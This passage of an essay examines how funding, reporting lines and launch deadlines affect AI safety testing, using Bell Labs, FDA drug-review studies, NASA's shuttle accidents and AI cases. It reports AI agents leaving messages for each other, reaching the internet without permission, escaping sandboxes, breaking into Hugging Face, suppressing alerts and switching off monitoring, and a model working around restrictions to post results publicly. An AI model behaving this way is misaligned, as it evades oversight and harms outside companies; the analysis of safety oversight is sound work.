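Some of this applies to AI safety. A product group has good reason to pay for a more accurate classifier, because customers complain when the old one blocks harmless requests, but much less reason to pay for a study of whether models two generations from now could hide their reasoning. Divisional funding would therefore tend to drop research that could warn of dangers while keeping research that leads to safeguards. Citation counts can't show whether central funding would preserve those warnings, because the companies in the sample wanted their laboratories to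 succeed, and an influential patent rarely gives a company reason to delay a product, as a safety warning might.

Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, shows both the strength and the limits of central funding. For decades, local telephone companies paid AT&T a fee that helped finance research, and they recovered the cost through regulated telephone bills. Researchers could count on that money for years at a time, and in 1947 they invented the transistor. In 1984 the government's antitrust case, which had little to do with the quality of the laboratory's science, broke up AT&T. AT&T lost the local companies and their fees, which had been the laboratory's most dependable source of money. The laboratory passed to a new company, Lucent, in 1996. In 2008 its next owner, Alcatel-Lucent, withdrew from basic physics to concentrate on work closer to its markets.

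An earlier case at Bell Labs is closer to the position of AI safety researchers. In the 1930s, the engineer Clarence Hickman built a working answering machine there that recorded on magnetic tape. Mark Clark (1993) found in *Suppressing Innovation* that AT&T's managers kept such machines from customers because they feared people would use the telephone less if their calls might be recorded. Central funding had left Hickman free to build the machine, but he had no say in what AT&T did with it.

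### Separate teams with a senior sponsor

In *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004), Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman tried to separate the effect of a unit's independence from that of its ties to senior managers. They studied 35 attempts by 15 business units in nine industries to launch a breakthrough product or service.

| How the company organised the venture | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
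|---|---|---|
| Inside the existing departments | 7 | About a quarter |
| A team drawn from several departments, within the existing organisation | 9 | None |
| A separate team outside the management hierarchy | 4 | None |
| A separate unit whose head belonged to the existing senior hierarchy | 15 | More than 90 percent |

In the last arrangement, which O'Reilly and Tushman call ambidextrous, the new unit has its own staff, processes and culture. Senior executives make sure it can draw on the older business's money, skills and customers. All four separate teams without that support failed, which suggests that independence alone is not enough.

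The groups are small, but the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. More than 90 percent of 15 means at least 14 successes. If both kinds of separate unit had been equally likely to succeed, all four unsupported teams would have failed only about once in 775 tries. A more serious problem is that executives may have given the best arrangement to the ventures they already believed in.

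Ventures that changed structure partway through help a little with this problem, because comparing a venture with its earlier self depends less on which ideas were promising at the start. Eight ventures switched to the ambidextrous form, and seven of them improved markedly. Three switched away from it, and two of those got much worse. But a company that reorganises a struggling venture may also give it a new leader and more money, and any of these changes could have produced the improvement.

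For an AI company, the result supports giving a research unit a sponsor among the most senior executives, who can get it computing time and early access to models. It is less informative about whether that sponsor will welcome bad news. The top executives at these companies presumably all wanted the new product to sell, whereas a safety unit may do its best work by finding a fault in a model that its sponsor is about to release.

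### Research that counts against the product

Central funding may protect safety research less well at an AI company than at a large industrial group. If a laboratory at a company with twenty divisions finds that one division's product is dangerous, headquarters risks a small part of its revenue. An AI company often sells a few closely related models, so its headquarters loses about as much from a damaging finding as its product group does. Moving the research budget from the product group to headquarters therefore adds little protection. AT&T was in a similar position when it kept the answering machine off the market, because nearly all its revenue came from telephone service.

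A formal guarantee can protect a research unit, but only in the ways it specifies. The Pentagon's test office checks whether major weapons work before the government spends billions on them, so its findings can count against programmes that the department wants. Congress requires the office to exist, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*. Hegseth said this would save $300 million a year. Two Democratic members of Congress called the cuts dangerous and said they put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). The office still had a director in June 2026, so the requirement had kept it open, but it had not prevented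 Hegseth from halving the staff.

An AI company that wanted to protect long-range research would have to commit staff and computing time for more than one budget year. Even promising a specific amount may not be enough. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power, but the team lasted less than a year. Managers would find it harder to break such a promise if the money already belonged to an outside institute like the one the WMD Commission proposed. But the institute's researchers, like other outsiders, would still need the company's permission to study its unreleased models.

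## How a launch date limits testing

Moving long-range research into its own unit does not help launch testing, which still has to happen while engineers keep changing the model and finish by a date executives have already picked. If training runs late and the launch date does not change, there is less time for testing because it comes last.

Shortening a testing period usually cuts the amount of testing by a larger percentage than the time, because part of the period goes to preparation. Suppose a team has 30 days and needs five of them to write scenarios and connect the model to its tools. At 120 test sessions a day, it can run 3,000 sessions in the remaining 25 days. If the period shrinks to seven days, the team has two days for testing and can run 240 sessions. The 77 percent cut in time has reduced the number of sessions by 92 percent.

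A fixed date also affects the quality of the tests. Testers have less time to find out how well the model can do a dangerous task when given better instructions, extra tools or further training. They may have to test an earlier version because the final one isn't ready. If they find a fault late, engineers won't have time to both fix it and have the fix retested. For the invented coding assistant, the filter took four days and the retest three, so with nine days of testing, only a fault found in the first two days would leave time for both.

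### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of sessions, and one session's result has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single session goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n sessions all go well is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Test sessions | Failure in 1 of 100 | Failure in 1 of 1,000 | Failure in 1 of 10,000 |
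|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | More than 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% | 95% |

For the team that went from 3,000 test sessions to 240, the chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 1,000 sessions would drop from 95 percent to 21 percent. A product with a million sessions a day would produce that failure about a thousand times a day.

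As a rule of thumb, testers need about 3/p sessions for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs in a fraction p of sessions. A team that sees no failures in n sessions can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 sessions without a failure, the model might still fail in one session out of a hundred.

Small samples are a problem for retests too. The coding assistant switched off its log in 3 of 40 sessions before the repair and in 1 of 40 afterwards. This is weak evidence that the repair worked, because if the filter had done nothing and the true rate were still 3 in 40, the team would see one failure or none about 19 percent of the time. A retest of 400 sessions would practically rule out such a chance result, but a team with one day left before launch can't run it.

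### What the formula leaves out

The formula overstates the chance of finding a fault when sessions resemble one another. Suppose a fault appears every time in one scenario out of 1,000 and never in the others. A team short of time writes ten scenarios and runs each of them 300 times. It has run 3,000 sessions but tried only ten scenarios, so its chance of finding the fault is 1 percent, not the 95 percent the formula gives. Writing varied scenarios takes people's time, so it is an obvious thing to cut.

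Testing also has to detect the failure when it occurs. If the software that scores the sessions misses half of all failures, 3,000 sessions give a 78 percent chance of catching one that occurs in 1 in 1,000 sessions. Failures may also occur at a different rate in use than in testing. Attackers look for the conditions under which safeguards fail, and a model that can distinguish a test from real work might behave better in the test.

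In tests for dangerous abilities, the number of sessions may hardly matter. If a model could help design a pathogen after further training on specialist data, a thousand more runs without that training won't reveal it. The result depends on the testers' effort and skill, which formulas for independent trials don't measure.

### Drug reviews with a deadline

The best evidence from outside AI on how deadlines affect safety reviews comes from medicine. Until 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. Congress then let it collect fees from drug companies on condition that it decided nine out of ten applications on time. The limit was six months for priority drugs, which treat conditions without good alternatives, and twelve months (later ten) for the rest. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for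 staff.

In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems once on the market. FDA staff disputed this the same year. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), using data from a longer period that covered 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They first established that deadlines changed the timing of approvals. Among priority drugs still under review, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before Congress set deadlines, there was no such peak in the sixth month.

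Among 337 drugs approved under the deadlines, they then compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others. The near-deadline group had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning, the most prominent safety warning on a drug's label, and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. Safety alerts were also more common. The withdrawal estimate is very imprecise because withdrawals are rare, and its standard error implies a range from about 1.5 to 32.

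Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the harm came from the last steps of a review, when staff consult outside advisers and settle the label's wording. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff had complained of a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee. There was weaker evidence that this was especially true just before a deadline, as the effect was statistically significant in only one of two models.

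In *Time Enough for Safety*, two of the FDA critics from 2008 and a colleague (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) rejected the new results. They wrote that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis ignored obvious differences between the drugs. Once they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. A larger FDA team reached a similar result with the agency's internal records. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) followed 219 drugs and found no association between later safety problems and how close to the deadline the agency had approved them. They concluded that reviewers probably couldn't have foreseen these problems from the available data, in which case more time would not have helped.

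The FDA staff had better records than outsiders, but they were judging their own agency's work. Mezher (2017) reports in *FDA Officials* that the team included the head of the office that monitors drugs after approval. Their sample had only 11 withdrawals and 30 drugs with new boxed warnings, so they could easily have missed a doubling of the risk.

Researchers outside the agency found such a doubling in the same year. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, studied 222 drugs and biological treatments approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (range 1.2 to 3.1). The researchers counted official safety communications as well as warnings and withdrawals, for a total of 123 events, which may partly explain why they found a difference that the FDA team didn't.

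They also found that treatments reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of later problems, so a fast review is evidently not dangerous in itself. Reviewers probably finish quickly when the evidence is clear, which leaves more of the doubtful drugs still under review near the deadline. Those drugs might have had more problems however long the review took, and this is the main difficulty with all these comparisons.

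Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided part of this difficulty by looking at dates unrelated to any particular drug. Across regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia, nearly 19 percent of approvals came in December, compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also bunched at the ends of months and before holidays. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year only in Asia. No regulator had a formal year-end quota, and it looks as if officials were simply trying to finish pending work before these dates.

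Drugs approved just before these dates had more reports of harm, including hospitalizations and deaths. The difference remained after Cohen and colleagues controlled for disease, market size and priority status, and drugs approved in December were no more novel than others. Reports of harm are a rough measure, because widely used drugs get more of them. But it's hard to see why riskier drugs would happen to come up for approval before a holiday, so this study is better evidence of rushing than the disputed work on formal deadlines.

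Cohen and colleagues point out that people can count a regulator's drug approvals at once, while side effects may take years to appear. This gives a rushed regulator a reason to approve a drug rather than reject it. An AI company has the same reason to lean towards release, and it also earns revenue from releasing.

Deadlines affect AI testing differently from drug review. A drug company finishes its trials before it applies, so an FDA reviewer in a hurry reads the same evidence less carefully. AI testers produce much of the evidence themselves, so when they hurry, there is less of it. But an AI company can change a safeguard within days of a launch, which makes some mistakes easier to correct than a bad drug label.

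### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, in May 2024. The launch was the first big test of the company's new procedure for measuring catastrophic risks. In July, The Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed the evaluations into a week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had sent invitations to a launch party before the tests began, and three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry.

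A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the team had a week for its tests and said this was enough time to complete them, though he admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team did not want to repeat it. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it had held back some audio and visual features for more safety work. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) gives the testing time as nine days, citing unnamed sources. The two figures may cover different work, since OpenAI's account of GPT-4o describes other testing besides the preparedness tests, in which outside red teamers tried an earlier version while engineers were still developing its safeguards.

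The team prepared sensibly. It rehearsed the tests for weeks so that it could start as soon as the model arrived, and it spent hundreds of thousands of dollars booking human evaluators in several cities. In the arithmetic above, a team that finishes its five days of preparation before the model arrives can run 840 sessions in a week instead of 240. This raises its chance of catching a 1-in-1,000 failure from 21 percent to 57 percent, still well below 95 percent.

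The team and the company's leaders also agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback let the company act on a bad result without missing its launch date, which probably made such a result easier to report. But employees expected GPT-4o to pass, so the episode doesn't show whether the leaders would have used the fallback.

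Less than a year later, Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months of testing. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week for o3, a more capable reasoning model, and that one of them called the schedule reckless.

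The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the loss, because by 2025 OpenAI had tests and software that its staff had to invent for earlier models. A more specific complaint was about how hard the testers had tried. OpenAI had said it would check for misuse with models specially trained for the dangerous task, which takes custom data and outside experts. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports the Financial Times' finding that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, included such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model. Extra sessions with the ordinary version of o3 would not have supplied the missing results.

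OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also noted that no standard required this kind of extra training, which is correct but doesn't explain why it had left the newer models out.

### Tests on earlier versions

The same report discussed the testing of checkpoints, or snapshots. A former OpenAI technical employee called it bad practice to release a different version from the one tested. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

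Testing a checkpoint is often the only way to fit in slow tests that involve people before launch, such as Anthropic's biology trials for Mythos Preview. Anthropic argues that versions with similar scores on automated tests are similar, which is reasonable for abilities. If two versions score about the same on a wide range of biology questions, a trial with human participants would probably give similar results for both.

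Testing earlier versions of a model works less well for behaviour, because engineers may change behaviour on purpose late in training. Anthropic's engineers did so after the incidents with Mythos Preview, so tests on the earlier versions would have made the final model look worse than it was. If a late change introduced a fault, the earlier tests would make the model look safer than it was, which is the more dangerous error.

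Showing that a rare failure is equally common in two versions takes far more sessions than finding the failure. Suppose it becomes twice as common, rising from 1 in 1,000 sessions to 2 in 1,000. A team needs about 23,000 sessions with each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test. A few days of testing can therefore support the claim that two versions are "nearly identical" in their common behaviour, but can hardly support it for rare behaviour.

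### How far automation makes up for lost time

OpenAI's defence is strong for tests made up of many similar sessions that a computer can score. These sessions can run in parallel, so the number completed depends more on computing time than on the days left before launch. With 5,000 chips, for example, OpenAI could finish its automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in about six days. A well-equipped team in 2026 can run more sessions in a week than testers could once run in months, and all of those sessions count in the detection formula.

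When people have to read the results, their time limits how much testing can be done. If the scoring software wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless sessions, 3,000 such sessions produce about 30 false alarms. One person who spends ten minutes on each can check them in about five hours. With 30,000 sessions, checking takes about 50 hours. Another model can do some of the reading, but then someone has to find out how often that model is wrong.

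Companies can also spread tests through training, so that the final days mostly confirm what earlier results suggested. This makes a short final period much less worrying, provided the team repeats the same tests on each version and little changes after the last full round. Spreading tests out helps least with faults that nobody has thought to test for. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic learned of the most concerning behaviour from later monitoring, not from its 24-hour check. More than five weeks passed between the start of wide internal use and the company's decision about release, and a larger batch of automatic tests on the first day might not have revealed some of what the company learned in that time.

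Faster tests don't by themselves give decision-makers more time to think, either. Before the GPT-4o tests, the preparedness team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the risk scores and advises the company's leaders, that it would have limited time with the results. Carpenter and his colleagues suspected that this is the stage of a review where deadlines cause harm. A company that automates its tests could spend the days it saves on reading the results and fixing faults, but it could just as easily launch earlier.

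## Why a review at release comes too late for some risks

Extra testing time before a launch helps only with harm that begins at launch. A model can also do damage earlier, while engineers train it, evaluators test it or staff use it for their own work. If a company reviews its models only just before release, this damage can happen before any review.

### METR's argument

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued for earlier safety checks in early 2025. Most companies' safety policies, and much of METR's own evaluation work, concentrated on tests before public release. Testing at that point makes sense for cars, toys and medical devices, because the main risk is to customers and nobody has bought the product yet. METR argued that a powerful model can also harm people who never use it.

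Someone could steal the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and run the model if they had enough chips. An employee could secretly use the model for something dangerous. The model could also pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers, and it might do so while still in training.

Of these risks, theft is the hardest to undo. A company can end the risk from customers' or staff's use of a model by withdrawing their access, but if it stops a training run, the weights can still be stolen. METR pointed out that laboratories working on dangerous pathogens need strong security long before anyone uses the results, and thought AI developers should also have it that early.

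METR still considered tests before release necessary, but it also wanted companies to forecast what their next models could do, test for dangerous abilities at least before wide internal use, improve security and monitoring, and be more open about unreleased models. At the time, its argument concerned what could happen, and it gave no example of a model that had caused such harm.

### The attack on Hugging Face

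An example came in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents, meaning that they carried out long tasks by themselves, in a test of how well they could attack software. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards so that the test would show their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of these dates:

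| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices some of the messages and internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team responds to an outage that the agents caused; after repairs, testing resumes |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
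| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of these agents took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data. On 17 July, before it knew of its part in the attack, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected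 OpenAI's data.

Afterwards, OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed several training runs. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, was still on hold on 18 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so there was no launch review that could have caught the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part, but a launch review of that model would mainly have covered the version customers get, with its usual safeguards in place.

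The activity that went wrong was also a safety evaluation. OpenAI runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so it has to run them before the launch decision. Simply running more of these tests before each launch would have meant more sessions in which agents could get out.

A review before the July tests might not have prevented the attack either, because the reviewers would have needed to know about the warning signs that some people at OpenAI had seen in late May. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about them or understand what they meant. The alert that started the investigation came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access.

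### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

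The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes Bonta blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". His office says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he also describes the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

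OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. There is some support for this, since Anthropic has revealed that its model Claude escaped from testing and breached three companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But an industry-wide problem can still be worse at a company that takes less care.

These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. By OpenAI's own account, a warning failed to reach the right people. A culture of haste could explain that, but so could ordinary bad communication between teams. Pressure to launch probably wasn't the direct cause, since the main model was never going on sale. Bonta's complaint about rapid development could still be right, because a company can rush its research too.

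### OpenAI's reviews by stage

OpenAI used to concentrate its reviews on release. In 2023 it explained that a joint board with Microsoft approved the release of models above a certain level of ability, but was not responsible for reviewing earlier steps such as the decision to train a model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* went further for the most dangerous models. If a model reached the High threshold, the company would not deploy it until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. If it reached the next threshold, Critical, the company also required safeguards during development, whether or not it planned a release.

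Two days after Bonta sued, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a three-stage system in which a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. A safety advisory group and a board committee may also be involved.

In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes, or isolated computing environments. The company does not yet trust a new model to behave well, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the sandboxes, so that it can find weaknesses before a model in training does.

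During internal deployment, the model may have access to the wider internet and the company's chat system, code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the new system. Isolation offers less protection then, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on live monitoring, which covers every internal use that involves tools. But Bonta notes that in early October the company reported that agents in internal use could suppress alerts and switch monitoring off.

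External deployment makes the model available to customers and the public. The review before this stage most resembles a traditional launch review, but the model should already have passed an earlier review by then.

The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in the research stage, so even a review before internal deployment would have come too late. OpenAI partly addressed this problem in September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

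OpenAI has since stopped research when no launch was involved. On 20 September, about ten weeks after the attack, a research model in training got past the new isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. The halt is good evidence that somebody at OpenAI can now stop research for safety reasons, although the isolation had failed again.

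### Checks before internal use

Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview covered only the step to wider internal use, so it was narrower than OpenAI's three-stage system. Both companies have adopted the minimum that METR asked for, a check before most staff can use a model. Anthropic's check came after much of the training, so it could not have prevented harm during that training.

Some faults appear only when people start using a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work for very long periods, that did things the company's existing tests had missed. In one task, it was told to post results only to an internal chat channel, but it spent an hour looking for a way around its restrictions and then posted the results on a public website as well. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added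 a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor.

OpenAI concludes that tests before deployment need to be combined with limited, monitored use and an ability to pause, which fits Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview. This is a fair qualification of METR's argument, because even with a strict check before internal use, it matters a great deal how many people get the model first and what the model can access.

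California's SB 53 is less strict than either company's procedure. Developers must manage the risk from internal use and summarise it every quarter, but they do not have to wait for approval before staff start using a model. The Hugging Face episode took ten weeks from the first message to OpenAI's announcement, so the whole episode could have happened between two summaries.

SB 53 is also concerned with much larger disasters than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with the law, gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident as examples of severe harm. The attack is still evidence of what a similar model might do to a hospital or a bank. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released, but it applies to internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get around the company's oversight.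 The November system covers internal use more fully, but OpenAI could probably relax the extra parts without breaking SB 53.

### What earlier reviews demand of a safety team

Reviewing models at every stage takes more of a safety team's time than reviewing them only at release. With four launches a year, the hypothetical team of ten had 65 percent of its 460 person-weeks left for research. If each of those four models also needs a review during training and another before internal use, at 15 person-weeks per review, that share falls to 39 percent.

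Models that never go on sale also need the two early reviews. If the company trains four such models a year, the team has 13 percent of its time left, the same as if it supported ten launches. That figure is somewhat too low, because early tests can replace some of the work before launch. But a company that sizes its safety team by the number of launches will fail to account for unreleased models, like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

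The team also has to see what happens during training. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Someone who tested only the finished model would not have seen that rise. OpenAI found it with monitors it had improved after the incident, so a team with full access in June might still have missed it. Reviewers would also need enough security expertise to judge the test environment, since even a well-understood model can escape a weak sandbox.

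Finally, the right to delay a launch doesn't help a safety team with a model that is never launched. The team would need the power to stop a training run or a test, which would delay researchers. They may have good reasons to object, since an 11-day halt delays everyone who needs the same models, and a test of dangerous abilities often has to run with safeguards reduced. If the safety team reports to the head of research, that person has the same conflict of interest as the vice-president whose bonus depended on the launch date. If the safety team runs the test itself, someone outside the team should be able to stop it.

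Someone also has to be able to use that power outside office hours. The break-in at Hugging Face began on a Saturday, and OpenAI's alert came on a Sunday eight days later. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend an alarm that contacts someone on call and automatically pauses the run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The person on call then has to decide whether to restart the run, perhaps while a research team waits.

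## How the reporting line and the budget affect what a safety unit reports

If the manager of the person on call leads the research team that is waiting for the run, restarting it is the easier choice, even if nobody says so. The same pressure can affect written findings, because the manager who sets a tester's pay and decides how many people the unit can hire is often the first to hear what the tester found.

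### What a manager can do with bad news

A manager can pass a finding up unchanged, soften it or hold it back. Softening is the easiest to defend. In the first version of the invented example, the coding assistant had switched off its log in 3 of 40 sessions, and the chief executive read one line saying the team had found a problem and a fix was in place. The line was true, and a manager who has to fit ten findings on a page must leave things out, but the line omitted that the fix might not work.

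Staff also adjust their reports to the reaction they expect. A tester who has seen a colleague lose a promotion after an unwelcome report may describe the next fault more mildly, or decide it needs another month of study. The manager then has nothing to suppress, so an investigator who later looks for a suppressed report won't find one.

Each manager between a safety tester and the top of the company may fail to pass on a warning. If each one passes on a serious warning four times out of five, 80 percent of warnings reach the top through one manager and 41 percent through four. A second route to the top that works half the time would raise the 41 percent to 70, provided the two routes fail independently. They won't if the same manager can make staff afraid to use either. Some filtering is useful, though, because managers also stop false alarms, and a chief executive who receives every alarm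 may stop reading them.

A short reporting line doesn't remove the conflict of interest. OpenAI's joint head of research and safety can hear about a safety finding quickly, but is also responsible for the research.

The budget affects whether a safety unit makes a finding at all, before the reporting line can affect what happens to it. A unit that answers directly to the chief executive but has no money for computing time will have little to report. Whoever controls the budget can also respond to an unwelcome report by paying for fewer tests the next year, without arguing against the report.

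### NASA before the Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, noticed after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. On the evening before the launch, NASA's Marshall centre held a teleconference with Thiokol, which made the boosters, and nobody thought to invite a safety representative.

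At Marshall, which was responsible for the boosters, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development. At the Kennedy launch site, most safety offices reported to the supervisors who prepared the shuttles for flight. NASA's chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety and a staff of 20. Two of them worked on shuttle safety, one for a quarter of their time and the other for a tenth.

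NASA's own records contained the warning signs, but nobody had assembled the figures. On the first nine shuttle flights, engineers found one O-ring problem in the type of joint that later failed. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, they found such problems on more than half. Marshall's head of reliability told the Rogers Commission that once someone assembled the figures, the data "just jumps off the page".

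This looks more like a shortage of people and attention than a boss suppressing a report. Marshall's safety staff had shrunk while the number of flights grew. In 1983 NASA also stopped requiring its centres to report most flight safety problems to the shuttle programme office in Houston. Houston's own safety director had proposed the change to cut paperwork. A better reporting line might not have helped with either failure.

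A third failure fits the usual story better. After an earlier flight badly damaged an O-ring, Marshall placed a formal constraint on the next six launches, which meant the problem was serious enough to justify not flying. Marshall did not tell the programme office about the constraint, although the rules required it to.

### A new reporting line with the old budget

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator, with authority over safety work across the agency and enough staff of its own. NASA created the office in July 1986, with its head reporting to the administrator. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the head had no direct authority over safety work across the agency, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on NASA's programmes and centres for money.

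Congress's auditors objected in 1990 that the safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. Most NASA safety managers seemed to think that central funding would make them independent, but NASA never introduced it. Programmes continued to buy safety services from the centres, so a programme's budget affected how much checking it received. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that programmes therefore "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them".

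The reporting lines had also come to overlap. One official in Houston held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. He advised the shuttle programme's manager on safety and also ran headquarters' safety review before each launch, so he was reviewing his own work. Headquarters formally had a separate source of information, but it relied on someone who also worked for the programme.

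Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, again killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch, and engineers had spent part of the flight estimating the damage. They used a model built from tests with much smaller pieces. At the bottom of one slide, they noted that this piece might be 640 times larger than those in the tests, but the slide's heading suggested that the model tended to overestimate damage. The engineers' briefing took 40 minutes, and the mission's managers then discussed the damage for three. The message got shorter at each step, which could happen without anyone intending harm.

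Safety staff belonged to all three groups that dealt with the foam, but they were largely silent. The Board blamed their lack of capability and resources independent of the shuttle programme. They could approve the programme's engineering analysis or argue against it in a meeting where the programme nearly always had more information and more analysts. A safety unit's budget can therefore keep its staff quiet even if nobody threatens them.

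Among these cases, the years from 1986 to 2003 come closest to testing the effect of a new reporting line with the old budget. However, the new safety office also lacked authority, so either that or the budget could explain the silence.

The Board's main remedy dealt with both the reporting line and the budget. It proposed an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements, decide alone whether to waive them and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Headquarters would pay for it directly. The Christian Science Monitor's *A harsh critique of NASA's culture* noted that the Board wanted a detailed plan for the authority before the shuttle flew again.

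NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer and reorganised it in 2006. In June of that year, the chief engineer and the head of safety opposed the next launch because they were worried about foam on the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway based on his own judgement of the risk, and the shuttle returned safely. Their warning had reached the person in charge without being softened, which had not happened with Challenger or Columbia.

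### Boeing's engineers

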